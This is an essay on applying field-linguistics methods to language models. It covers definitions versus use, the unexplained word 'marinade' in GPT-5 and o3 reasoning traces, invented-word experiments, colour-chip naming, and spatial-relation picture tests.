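An English speaker asked to define "climb" may well say "go up", yet the same speaker will accept "She climbed down the ladder". People learn most words by hearing and using them, so speakers asked for a definition have to work one out, often from the first examples that come to mind. Field linguists therefore treat a consultant's definition as one more candidate meaning to test, as Bohnemeyer tested the gloss "blow out".

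A human consultant's definition at least reflects the speaker's own experience of the word. A language model may only be repeating a dictionary definition from its training text, which would be good evidence of what the word means in English but poor evidence of how the model uses it.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often models define a concept correctly and then misapply it. They start from the reason people trust exams. An interpretation of a concept, f, is a function that takes a string, such as a definition or an example, and returns 1 if the string is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly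 and also write faulty haikus, all with the same fault. A short exam can therefore catch every common misunderstanding. The researchers call a minimal set of questions S that does this a keystone:

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

F_h is the set of interpretations that people have. In a field linguist's terms, a keystone contains a discriminating context for every human misunderstanding. But a model might have an interpretation outside F_h, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

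The researchers took a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. The concepts came from literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The researchers themselves graded the 224 definitions and found 94.2% correct. Each model then had to use the concepts in three ways.

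| Task | What the model had to do | Published failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether an example is an instance of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Produce an instance that meets stated constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it does, or doesn't, qualify | 0.40 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of wrong answers about concepts that the model had defined correctly. Classification questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses will get half of them right. The researchers doubled the error rate for this task so that 1 means guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The other two rates needed no adjustment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generation tasks, while Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

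In the researchers' opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, then failed to write a rhyme that fit it. When asked whether its words rhymed, it answered correctly that they didn't.

### Would people do better?

The keystone argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it. The researchers give examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, but they didn't set the same tasks to people. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, the author regrets the missing human baseline but guesses that people would still fail less often than the 20–30% the post gives for the models. (The post halves all three failure rates, although only the classification rate had been doubled, so the models' real rates on the other two tasks are higher.) The guess seems safe for rhymes but less safe for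 psychological biases, where the models had to match experts' verdicts on posts from a Reddit forum in which people ask whether they are overreacting. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy may still disagree with an expert about whether a stranger has committed it.

The formal definition of understanding is also very strict. It requires f = f* on every string, so a single slip counts as a different interpretation. But a tired person can miss a rhyme without having an unusual concept of rhyme. A linguist would distinguish a slip from a misconception by checking whether the same mistake recurs in the same kind of case.

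Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models apply concepts consistently. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only about 2%. The published scores, 0.64 and 0.04, are again twice these rates. The researchers conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent as well as mistaken. That fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. DeepSeek-R1 may have had stable concepts that differed from the graders', or it may have had trouble with the extra constraints, such as the number of players in a game. One would have to examine its actual mistakes to tell which.

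Requiring more than a definition helped only a little. The researchers simulated keystones that also included some correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. That test is strict, because a model that gets each question right 90% of the time, independently, will get ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

In a second procedure, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The average failure rate was 0.62, or 31% before doubling. The researchers call this a lower bound, because a model that rejects its own answer must have made an error in either the answer or the grading. However, the error could be a slip in arithmetic or in reading the question.

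The missing human baseline matters most for the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways no human does. It matters much less for predicting how a model will use a word, because a correct definition was an unreliable guide to how these seven models used the word, however well people would have done.

### Definitions and the models of 2026

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Newer evidence on whether models can recognise a correct definition comes from *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026). The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. They made some by deleting a phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter", and others by replacing key words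 with related ones.

Most of the models caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for invented reasons. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. The researchers had expected models to accept the correct definitions, which were probably in their training text, and to miss many of the subtle changes in the false ones.

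The prompt asked whether a "technical definition" was correct, and a model could have answered "False" because the definition was wrong or because it could have been more precise. Fieldworkers face the same ambiguity when a consultant rejects a sentence. Other researchers have found that models tend to say "yes", the opposite of this bias toward "False", so a researcher can't assume which answer a model will favor. Researchers need to test the definitions a model accepts as much as the ones it writes.

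### An unfamiliar word: "marinade"

Sometimes no dictionary definition explains how a model uses a word. Many recent models write out reasoning, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, its evaluators repeatedly saw the word "marinade" in these traces. In one task, GPT-5 had to get a weaker model to solve coding problems. It wrote that it "must ensure marinade", followed by a colon and a note about calling a particular older model. The evaluators couldn't determine what the word meant.

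One user showed GPT-5 the passage, told it that it often used the word "marinade", and asked what the word meant. GPT-5 replied that it was its shorthand for a hard requirement, something that must be "baked into" the solution. Another user asked a similar question several times and got "must keep", "let this soak in" and a range of unrelated suggestions.

"Hard requirement" is a reasonable hypothesis, but GPT-5's answer adds little support for it. The passage already contained "must ensure", so anyone could have guessed a similar meaning without having seen the word before. The question also presupposed that the word had a special meaning. And GPT-5 had no access to the earlier run in the new conversation, so it was like a speaker reading a transcript of someone else from the same village. Such a speaker may know the local word or may be guessing from the sentence.

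One reader suggested ending the passage at "marinade, meaning" and letting the model continue. That would avoid the leading question, but it would only produce another definition.

### Testing the gloss

Suppose "marinade" could mark a hard requirement, mark emphasis of any kind, or be an empty filler like "um". The passage METR published can't distinguish the first two possibilities, because the item after "marinade" was probably both required and important. A better set of contexts would vary requirement and importance separately. The table shows how often the model should write "marinade" next to an item under each hypothesis.

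| Item in the task | Hard requirement | Emphasis | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required and important: the program must call model A | often | often | no difference |
| Required but minor: the file must end with a blank line | often | rarely | no difference |
| Important but not required: the data turn out to be unusually large | rarely | often | no difference |
| Neither: the folder has a long name | rarely | rarely | no difference |

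The two middle rows are the contexts that distinguish requirement from emphasis. A filler should be equally common in all four rows, though its frequency might depend on something else, such as the length of the trace or the preceding words. There is some evidence of this for o3, an earlier OpenAI model that also used the word. In one collection of its traces, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" came in the same string, "they parted disclaim marinade". Because these 100 occurrences repeat a set phrase, they are closer to one observation than to a hundred, and the phrase looks more like a verbal habit than a label for requirements.

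A substitution test would measure how the word affects the text that follows. Researchers could write a task that lets the program call either model A or model B, with B slightly cheaper. They would cut a trace off after "Now marinade: call model A", let the model continue, and record whether its finished program calls A. They would then run the same trace again with "requirement" or "importantly" in place of "marinade", and with the word deleted. If "marinade" means a hard requirement, it should have about the same effect as "requirement". If it marks emphasis, it should work like "importantly", and if it is filler, deleting it should make no difference.

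Suppose the program calls A in 90% of tasks with "requirement", 70% with "importantly" and 50% with the word deleted. The researchers then try "marinade" in 20 different tasks, and the program calls A in 14 of them. If p is the rate a candidate predicts, the probability of this result is proportional to

p¹⁴ × (1 − p)⁶

With these invented figures, the result favours emphasis over requirement by about 22 to 1 but over filler by only about 5 to 1, so the researchers would want to run more tasks before ruling out filler.

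Deletion is informative only if nothing else in the passage carries the same meaning. If researchers deleted "marinade" from METR's passage, "must ensure" would still express a requirement, so the model might carry on as before even if "marinade" meant "requirement". The test also needs a control in which a random rare word replaces "marinade", because any odd word may affect the model's behavior, and even a meaningless word gives the model an extra step of computation.

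"Marinade" may have no single meaning. A researcher who worked on the o3 traces suspected that such words mean different things in different contexts, sometimes close to ordinary English and sometimes not. Researchers should therefore analyse coding tasks separately from other tasks before pooling them. They should also use a single version of the model, since OpenAI has found that the meaning of some terms in a model's reasoning changed during training.

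Outsiders can't easily run these tests because users see only summaries of o3's and GPT-5's reasoning. Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that model doesn't use this vocabulary.

### Odd words in a prompt

In a quick experiment, an outside user asked o3 for a sudoku puzzle and scattered "marinade", "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" through the request. The model made the puzzle without commenting on the words. When the user substituted other words, such as "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer", o3 described them in its visible reasoning as a stylistic choice. The user tentatively suggested that the first set of words were a kind of padding.

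The result is very weak evidence for that. Another user sent the same "glitch" prompt and found only a passing remark about wanting a "glitchy feel". "Glitch" is also an easier theme for a puzzle than "disclaim", so the model may have had more reason to take it seriously. When the second user tried near-synonyms of the original words, such as "renounce" and "sauce", o3 mentioned "renouncing references", which the prompt hadn't asked for. The summary might also have omitted a comment from the full reasoning. Most importantly, people often paste junk into prompts, and models are generally right to ignore it. How o3 treats "marinade" in someone else's request doesn't necessarily show what the word does in its own reasoning.

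### Invented and redefined words

Nobody knows what a model means by "marinade", so researchers can't check its definition against a right answer. If they assign a word a meaning themselves, they can check both the model's definition and its use of the word against that meaning.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on made-up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were invented, and some kept their usual meaning. The models answered multiple-choice questions about situations in which the terms occurred, at first without seeing the definitions, and the paper reports their error rates.

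| Model | Redefined common words | Invented words | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2% | 25.3% | 14.8% |
| GPT-6-astra | 36.5% | 12.7% | 4.2% |

Invented words caused fewer errors than redefined ones, probably because a familiar word already has a meaning that seems to fit. Familiar words also cause errors in real documents. One contract defined "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit and required the distributor to report any unauthorised use of them. When asked whether the distributor had to report a similar name that wasn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly only when it was given the definition.

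The researchers also had DeepSeek V4 Flash write its own explanation of each term without seeing the source, then answer the questions using that explanation. Accuracy was 69.9% with no definition, 70.8% with the model's own, and 96.6% with the real one. The model's own explanations corrected 86 answers and made 79 correct answers wrong. Something similar happened when a user asked GPT-5 about "marinade", except that GPT-5 was explaining a word from its own reasoning. When a model lacks the relevant information, a fluent explanation from it is about as likely to mislead as to help.

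Repeating a question did not reliably expose errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly at first, and on 93 of these it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. With redefined words, its stated confidence did not help identify wrong answers either. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one was slightly more likely to have the higher stated confidence.

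The strongest models follow a definition well when given one. On 1,244 human-written questions whose prompts gave a word a new meaning, GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. These tasks are simpler than writing a poem or constructing a game, so they don't overturn the results of Mancoridis and colleagues, but they suggest that newer models are much better at applying a stated definition correctly.

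The contract questions were harder. The definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, and about half of the original errors remained. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty questions, since models wrote most of the questions and their answer keys. When two other models checked samples of 20 questions, both agreed with the key on 18 of the made-up vocabulary questions but on only 13 of the contract questions.

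A model can also rely too heavily on a supplied definition. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave 150 familiar Mandarin nouns new meanings and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them into English. For example, a prompt might define *mǎnóng*, "programmer", as "apple". The models used the new meaning in 86% of translations when the sentence suited it, such as one about ripeness. They still used it in 64% when the sentence suited the old meaning, such as one about employment.

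The models also chose the new meaning more often when the Mandarin word was rare. Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered the new meaning's overall share from 75% to 57%. The most surprising result was that seven of the nine models usually used the new meaning even when told to rely on their knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any new rule. However, the statement that *mǎnóng* means "apple" came immediately after that instruction, and a model may have taken it as fact rather than as the rule it was supposed to ignore.

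These translations show how readily a model will swap one word for another, but "apple" is a meaning the model already has. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tested whether models could reason with new words. In a typical problem, several people stand in a line, and the model is told who is in front of whom for each pair of neighbours. The question is about the two ends. A second version rewrites some of the statements, changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", for example. A model that understands both phrases should give the same answer to both versions.

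Qwen3.5-27B answered 87.1% of the original problems correctly with the invented phrases "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than", and it gave the same answer to the original and rewritten versions 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy on the rewritten problems was 54.6% with "vorpward of" and "morpward of", barely better than guessing, even though the prompt defined each phrase as the reverse of the other.

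Raw agreement can be misleading here, because a model that says "yes" to nearly everything will agree with itself. Jiang and Zhai therefore corrected for it:

κ = (ι − ι₀) / (1 − ι₀), where ι₀ = q² + (1 − q)²

Here ι is the share of pairs with matching answers and q is the share of "yes" answers. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time would give matching answers on 82% of pairs from this bias alone, so for that model 82% agreement scores zero. For "vorpward" and "morpward", no tested model averaged more than 0.03.

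In "more zorbic than", the English words "more" and "than" already indicate an order, and "less" reverses it, so a model can solve the problem without learning anything about "zorbic". "Vorpward" contains no such clues, so the model has to use the rule it was given. One version of Qwen3.5-9B, after extra training on ordering problems, got 90.5% of the shorter "vorpward" problems right in their original form but only 60.0% after some statements were rewritten with the opposite word, "morpward". It had apparently worked out that "vorpward" puts people in order without properly connecting it to "morpward".

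This weakness may not extend to the strongest models. The "vorpward" results come from Qwen and Gemma models answering without a reasoning trace. On the same problems in ordinary English, with "in front of" and "behind", GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to 79.2% of pairs without reasoning and 99.4% with a high level of reasoning.

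## Colour chips: naming a controlled set of stimuli

Few people can define "blue" without mentioning something blue, but most English speakers can look at a paint sample and say whether the word fits. Linguists can therefore study colour words without asking for definitions. They show speakers a fixed set of colours covering the whole range and record the word speakers use for each.

Brent Berlin and Paul Kay made the method famous in 1969 with *Basic Color Terms*, a comparison of 20 languages. They used 320 standard colour chips made by the Munsell Color Company, in 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each as saturated (vivid) as the company could supply. Nine more chips ran from black through grey to white. Kay and Cook describe the procedure in *World Color Survey*. With the chips out of sight, the researchers first asked for the language's basic colour terms, meaning the smallest set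 of simple words the speaker could use to name any colour. Then they laid a clear acetate sheet over the chips, and the speaker used a grease pencil to mark every chip that a given word could name. The speaker also pointed out the best example of each word.

Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw their basic colour terms from the same eleven categories and add them in a partly fixed order. Critics objected that Berlin and Kay had tested only one speaker of most of the languages, in the San Francisco area, and that all the speakers also knew English.

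The World Color Survey, begun in 1976, responded to these objections. Fieldworkers tested speakers of 110 unwritten languages where they lived, an average of 24 per language, and looked for monolingual speakers. The survey added one whiter chip, for a total of 330, and dropped the opening interview. Fieldworkers showed the chips one at a time in a fixed, scrambled order and asked for a short name for each. The instructions, which the design studio Fathom has quoted, allowed about 40 minutes for the naming and recommended working in the shade on a sunny day. The speaker saw the whole array only afterwards, when choosing the best examples of each name.

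The change of procedure can affect where the boundaries fall. A speaker with a grease pencil can see all the neighbouring chips and may draw a tidier line than everyday usage would justify. In the survey, researchers instead reconstruct the line from 330 separate answers.

### Central and boundary chips

Suppose a speaker calls a clear blue chip *tavi*, an invented word. At least three candidate meanings fit.

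| Chip | "blue", excluding turquoise | "blue", including turquoise | "green or blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear blue | yes | yes | yes |
| Turquoise | no | yes | yes |
| Clear green | no | no | yes |

Testing more chips that are clearly blue would not rule out any of the three candidate meanings. If the speaker refuses to call the turquoise chip *tavi*, the word excludes turquoise. If the speaker accepts, their answer for the green chip distinguishes between the other two meanings.

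A word could realistically mean "green or blue". Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, report that most of the surveyed languages use a single word for green and blue, and that almost all group pink with red and orange with yellow. Asking for the best example of a word doesn't settle whether it has this broader meaning, because speakers of the surveyed languages chose best examples close to those that English speakers choose. Someone whose word covers both green and blue may well point to the chip that an English speaker would pick for "blue".

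Kay and Regier also tested whether colour words from different languages cluster. They located the centre of each word's range by averaging the chips that speakers gave that name, then measured how far that centre lay from the nearest centre in every other language. For comparison, they made 1,000 artificial versions of the survey by rotating each language's words a random distance around the hue circle. This kept the arrangement of words within each language but removed any agreement between languages. The real centres lay closer together than those in any artificial version.

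Languages differ more in where the boundaries between colours fall than in which colours are good examples of a category. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has boundaries in different places from English. In memory tests, speakers of each language are better at telling two colours apart when a boundary in their own language separates them. A fieldworker who tests only good examples will therefore tend to find familiar categories everywhere.

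### Vision-language models name the chips

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text, so researchers can show it the chips. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) did this in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* with six small open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They told each model that it was taking part in a colour-naming survey and asked for the most basic, common word for the colour in the picture. They allowed only one word and ruled out compounds and modifiers such as "light".

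The researchers scored the models' answers against human data for the 111 chips that people name most consistently. For all 330 chips, they scored the answers against the output of NICE and Benavente, two computer programs that predict human colour names.

| Model | 111 consistent chips | All 330, against NICE | All 330, against Benavente |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V | 100% | 78% | 76% |
| Molmo | 98% | 82% | 83% |
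| JanusPro | 98% | 81% | 81% |
| InternVL | 94% | 74% | 70% |
| MiniCPM-V | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 | 83% | 65% | 65% |

The scores for all 330 chips include the easy ones. If the models agree with people on the 111 consistent chips, GLM4.1V named only about two thirds of the other 219 as predicted. The models thus differ most from the human pattern on the chips that best distinguish between candidate meanings.

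But people disagree about those chips too. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) had 92 people freely name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in Kazakh, Russian or English. Their answers matched the intended category 74% of the time for highly saturated shades and 25% for dull ones. The survey's chips are as vivid as possible, so these figures don't carry over directly. Still, if 55% of English speakers call a chip green and 45% call it blue, many speakers will give the "wrong" answer. Part of the models' drop may reflect chips that have no single right name, and we would have to compare the models' answers with people's for each chip to know how much.

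Gomez-Villa and colleagues then tried a freer task with 957 colour samples from an earlier study of colour names. The prompt allowed any simple name or description in everyday language, and each model named each sample 100 times. The models had 21 terms in common, including the eleven basic English ones as well as "teal", "beige" and "maroon". These accounted for 67.7% of all answers. GLM4.1V and MiniCPM-V rarely used anything else. About half of Qwen2.5's answers were other terms, mostly basic words with a modifier, such as "light blue".

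The researchers contrast the 21 terms with the eleven basic categories of the human studies, but the two lists measure different things. Berlin and Kay wanted the smallest set of words that would cover every colour, so their list leaves out other words that English speakers use, such as "beige". A list of words that every model uses also depends heavily on the least fluent model. In French the models shared only six terms, and none of them was a word for green, although green was the colour they named most often. One model that phrased its answers differently would have been enough to remove *vert* from the list.

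The 100 answers per sample show how consistently a model names each one. InternVL used 29 different names all 100 times for at least one sample, while Qwen2.5 did so with only two. Gomez-Villa and colleagues call these samples foci, the usual term for best examples, but consistent naming doesn't make a sample a best example. A model that calls nearly every bluish sample "blue" will give that answer all 100 times even for some samples that are poor examples of blue.

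With access to a model's probabilities, a researcher could come closer to the original tasks. The best example of "blue" would be the chip for which the model gives "blue" the highest probability, and the boundary between green and blue would run where

log P("green" | chip) = log P("blue" | chip)

This gives a graded map from a single model, whereas a fieldworker needs many speakers to see where a boundary is blurred.

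Neither prompt mentioned that the model could decline to name a colour, as human speakers can. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza speakers, on average, named only about half of 23 colour tiles, and that "don't know" was the most common answer. A model that must always give a name will appear to have a word for every colour. Allowing the answer "no word fits" in the instructions would show which names it gives only because it has to.

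### Efficient vocabularies

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, studied colour vocabularies as whole systems. They tested 39 models, some much larger than those Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested, on the 330 chips. Each model had to choose from 14 English colour words rather than name the colours freely. In most of the tests, the model read three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue in the colour (its sRGB code) instead of seeing a picture.

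They wanted to know whether the models' vocabularies strike an efficient balance between simplicity and informativeness. A vocabulary with few colour words is simple but tells the listener little, and one with many words is informative but complex. Imel and Zaslavsky measure the balance as

F = I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

Here M is the speaker's impression of a colour, slightly blurred because perception is imprecise, W is the word, and U is the colour itself. I(M; W) is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's impression. I(W; U) is its accuracy, the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour. β sets the weight given to accuracy, and a vocabulary is efficient if, for some value of β, no other vocabulary has a lower F.

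Suppose all the chips need naming equally often. A language with one colour word has a complexity of zero and an accuracy of zero. A language with a separate word for each of the 330 chips has a complexity of log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits. Four words that each cover a quarter of the chips have a complexity of 2 bits. If each quarter is a compact block of similar colours, a listener who hears the word knows roughly which colour the speaker means. If each quarter is a random set of chips, the complexity is still 2 bits, but the listener learns almost nothing about the colour.

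Human languages come close to the efficient limit, at different points along it. In a review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) state that colour terms elicited from language models also come close to it. The study behind this claim supports it only for some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to both English and the limit, but many others didn't, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and some smaller models produced no coherent categories at all. A few models' colour categories were more like those of little-documented languages such as Mayoruna, spoken in Peru, than those of English.

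When Imel and Zaslavsky gave the best models the same colours in CIELAB, a coding designed to match human perception, instead of sRGB, the models' categories became much less like the English ones. This may be because web pages often put sRGB codes next to colour names. Showing pictures instead of numbers helped smaller models but not larger ones, some of which got worse. A researcher therefore can't assume that a map of a model's "green" made with one kind of input, such as numbers, holds for another, such as pictures.

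To check whether the models were only copying English, Imel and Zaslavsky had them learn invented words. They assigned words such as "tovo" and "feglu" to colours at random, showed a model some of the pairs, and had it label all 330 chips. The prompt called the numbers describing each chip "features" and never mentioned colour. A sample of the model's answers became the examples for the next round. Within about four rounds, the random systems were close to efficient. Gemini ended up with systems as varied in complexity as those of human languages, while the other three models drifted towards simpler ones.

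The experiment shows how a model extends a new word from a few examples. Given scattered instances of "tovo", these models tend to apply the word to a compact range of similar colours, as people do. Some candidate meanings are therefore more likely than others before any testing begins.

We can learn little about what a particular word means from efficiency alone, because all the surveyed languages are close to the limit of efficiency, yet their words for green differ. Efficiency also doesn't require anything like a human mind. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained simple networks to play a colour-guessing game, and the networks also developed efficient vocabularies.

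Successful communication is also a poor guide to the shape of a network's colour categories. Human categories are usually convex, meaning that any colour between two greens is also green. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) trained artificial speakers and listeners that communicated well but whose categories often weren't convex. A fieldworker who finds two greens can usually assume the shades between them are green too, but with a network it is safer to test the whole grid.

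The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. No comparable study of the strongest current models seems to have appeared, and they may well do better on the boundary chips.

### What flat chips leave out

The anthropologist Harold Conklin described the colour words of Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, in 1955. According to Languages of the World's *Hanunoo Color Categories*, the language has four general terms, which translate roughly as black, white, red and green. The choice of term also depends on whether a thing is wet or dry, fresh or withered. A shiny, wet, brown piece of newly cut bamboo is called *malatuy*, the "green" word, rather than *marara*, the "red" one.

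No Munsell chip is fresh or withered, so the chips cannot be used to choose between "green" and "green or fresh" as candidate meanings for *malatuy*.

The anthropologist John Lucy turned this into a general criticism. In a passage about universals that Kay and Cook quote, he objects that such work "sets up a procedure which guarantees both their discovery and their form". A researcher who shows people nothing but colours and asks for names will get answers that look like colour words. Majid distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the argument. In the weak version, the method misses parts of a word's meaning that its grammar and ordinary use would reveal. English, for example, has the verbs "blacken" and "whiten" but not "yellowen". In the strong version, "colour" may not be a category for the speakers at all, and the researcher has imposed it.

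Defenders of the method have answered the strong version of the objection fairly well. In Arrernte, an Australian language, colour words have no grammatical class of their own and belong to a larger group that describes surfaces. Yet when Arrernte speakers hear a colour word and say the first word that comes to mind, they overwhelmingly answer with another colour word. Kay and Regier's test also answers the complaint that researchers see clusters because they expect them, since a computer calculated the centres and distances.

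Majid points out that terms like *malatuy*, whose meanings include texture or succulence, still cover much the same ranges of hue and lightness as pure colour terms. Kay and Cook add that later analyses found Hanunóo fits the universal pattern. This is a good defence of the survey's conclusions about how languages divide up hue and lightness, but it doesn't show that *malatuy* means "green". A word can cover the same part of the chart as a colour term and still depend on something the chart leaves out. The weak version of Lucy's criticism therefore still holds for anyone who wants to know what a word means. To address this, *The language of vision I colour* (2007), a field manual, has researchers ask separately which terms describe colour alone and which combine it with material or texture.

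### Varying colour and freshness separately

Tests of models have the same limitation, but pictures can fix it. The English word "green" is a convenient test because "green" timber is freshly cut timber, whatever its colour. A researcher could photograph or render plants in four conditions and ask the model whether each one is "green".

| Pictured plant | "green in colour" | "fresh" | "green or fresh" | "green and fresh" |
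|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh and green | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dried but still green | yes | no | yes | no |
| Fresh but brown | no | yes | yes | no |
| Dried and brown | no | no | no | no |

The two middle rows give a different pair of answers for each candidate meaning. Most plants are green when fresh and brown when dry, so an ordinary collection of photographs would mostly show the combinations in the top and bottom rows, which can't distinguish the four meanings.

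Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed why the same object must appear in every condition. They rendered mugs, sofas, cubes and other objects in all 957 colours, and found that changing only the object changed the answers. InternVL added a modifier such as "light" to about 54% of its colour names for sofas but only 6% for cubes. If all the fresh things were leaves and all the dry things were sticks, a difference in the answers could come from the objects rather than from their freshness.

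Freshness also affects colour, because wet surfaces look darker and shinier. The researcher could cut a patch from each picture, average its colour and show it to the model as a plain chip. If the chips from the fresh and dry versions get the same answer but the whole pictures get different answers, colour can't explain the difference. Further pictures, such as an old stick that is wet or a plastic one that is shiny, could then separate properties that occur together in Conklin's bamboo.

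The researcher should also avoid asking "What colour is this?", because the question directs the model to colour, which is Lucy's objection again. The prompt should not describe the plant as fresh either, because the model may repeat the description. When Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models pictures and text that conflicted, many of the answers copied the text. The test also depends on the model being able to see that a plant is fresh, so the researcher should check this in separate conversations. Fieldworkers similarly screen speakers for colour blindness, or make sure that they recognise the objects in drawings used to study "in" and "on".

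Suppose a model accepts "green" for 96% of the fresh green plants, 94% of the dried green ones, 30% of the fresh brown ones and 4% of the dried brown ones. Freshness then adds 2 percentage points when the plant is green and 26 when it is brown. If "green" were purely a colour word, freshness should have no effect, and if it meant "green or fresh", the figure for fresh brown plants should be close to 100%. An intermediate result like this one could mean that freshness counts a little towards "green" in general, or that the model has learned the special use for timber. The researcher could compare newly cut logs with freshly picked brown mushrooms. If freshness matters only for the logs, the model has probably learned the timber sense. If it matters for the mushrooms too, the model's "green" extends beyond colour in a way that the ordinary English word doesn't, and English speakers should judge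 the same pictures to confirm the difference.

Testing *malatuy* itself would be harder. The pictures should show plants other than Conklin's bamboo, a well-known example that may be in the model's training data. That data probably contains very little Hanunóo beyond what linguists have written about the language, so the model's answers might show only how well it can apply Conklin's description.

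## Pictures of "in" and "on": checking that the model responds to the stimulus

A plain colour chip gives a speaker little to name except its colour. A drawing of a cup on a table shows two objects as well as the relation between them, and someone who hears only the words "cup" and "table" can guess that the answer will be "on". Anyone who uses pictures to study words like "in" and "on" therefore needs to check that the answers depend on the relation shown.

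### Seventy-one drawings

Most of this work uses the Topological Relations Picture Series, a set of 71 line drawings. Each shows one object touching, inside or near another, such as a ring on a finger, a fish in a bowl or a picture on a wall. The designers wanted to find where words for "in" and "on" stop applying, so many drawings fall between the clear cases.

An arrow marks one of the objects, and the fieldworker asks where it is. *Topological relations picture series* (Bowerman and Pederson, 1992) calls for a natural, everyday answer that relates the two objects. For a spider on a ceiling, "on the ceiling" will do, but "in the house" won't. Fieldworkers should also ask what a consultant could not say. For example, English speakers use both "on" and "on top of", but don't say raindrops are "on top of" a window.

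These follow-up questions matter because speakers usually volunteer only the word they prefer. Levinson and Meira (2003), in *'Natural Concepts' in the Spatial Topological Domain*, give an example from Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea. For clothes pinned to a line, two consultants first said *p:uu* and two said *'nedê*. The two who said *'nedê* also accepted *p:uu*, but the other two did not accept *'nedê*. This suggests that *p:uu* means "attached to" and *'nedê* means the narrower "attached by spiking". Speakers tend to choose the narrower word when they think it applies, just as English speakers choose "must" over "can".

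Levinson and Meira compared nine unrelated languages, with between one and 26 consultants each. When they mapped four of the languages onto the same arrangement of drawings, no two drawings in the "in" and "on" areas shared a word in all four. Only three "under" drawings were grouped together in all four languages. This counts against what many linguists had assumed, that "in" and "on" express basic notions found in every language. If they did, languages might disagree about borderline drawings but should group the clearest ones alike.

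Speakers of Tiriyó, a Cariban language of Brazil and Suriname, used 16 terms for the drawings. One means "in water", and another applies to things that hang down on both sides of a support. The term that covers the most drawings seems to mean "attached to", but most of those drawings would also fit "touching a surface that isn't horizontal". Chewing gum stuck to a table top distinguishes these meanings, because it is attached to a horizontal surface. Several speakers accepted the term for the gum, which supports "attached to".

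However, the drawings formed clusters across the nine languages, around notions such as attachment, containment and being on or over something. *"Natural concepts" revisited in the spatial-topological domain* (Carstensen, Kachergis and colleagues, 2019) also found substantial agreement across seven languages on the best examples of spatial terms. As with colour words, a researcher who tests only the best examples will miss much of what distinguishes one language from another.

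### Korean tight fit

Korean has no word that matches English "in". The verb *kkita* means roughly "fit tightly together", so it covers both putting a book into a fitted case ("in" in English) and adding a Lego brick to a stack ("on" in English). Putting an apple in a bowl takes a different verb.

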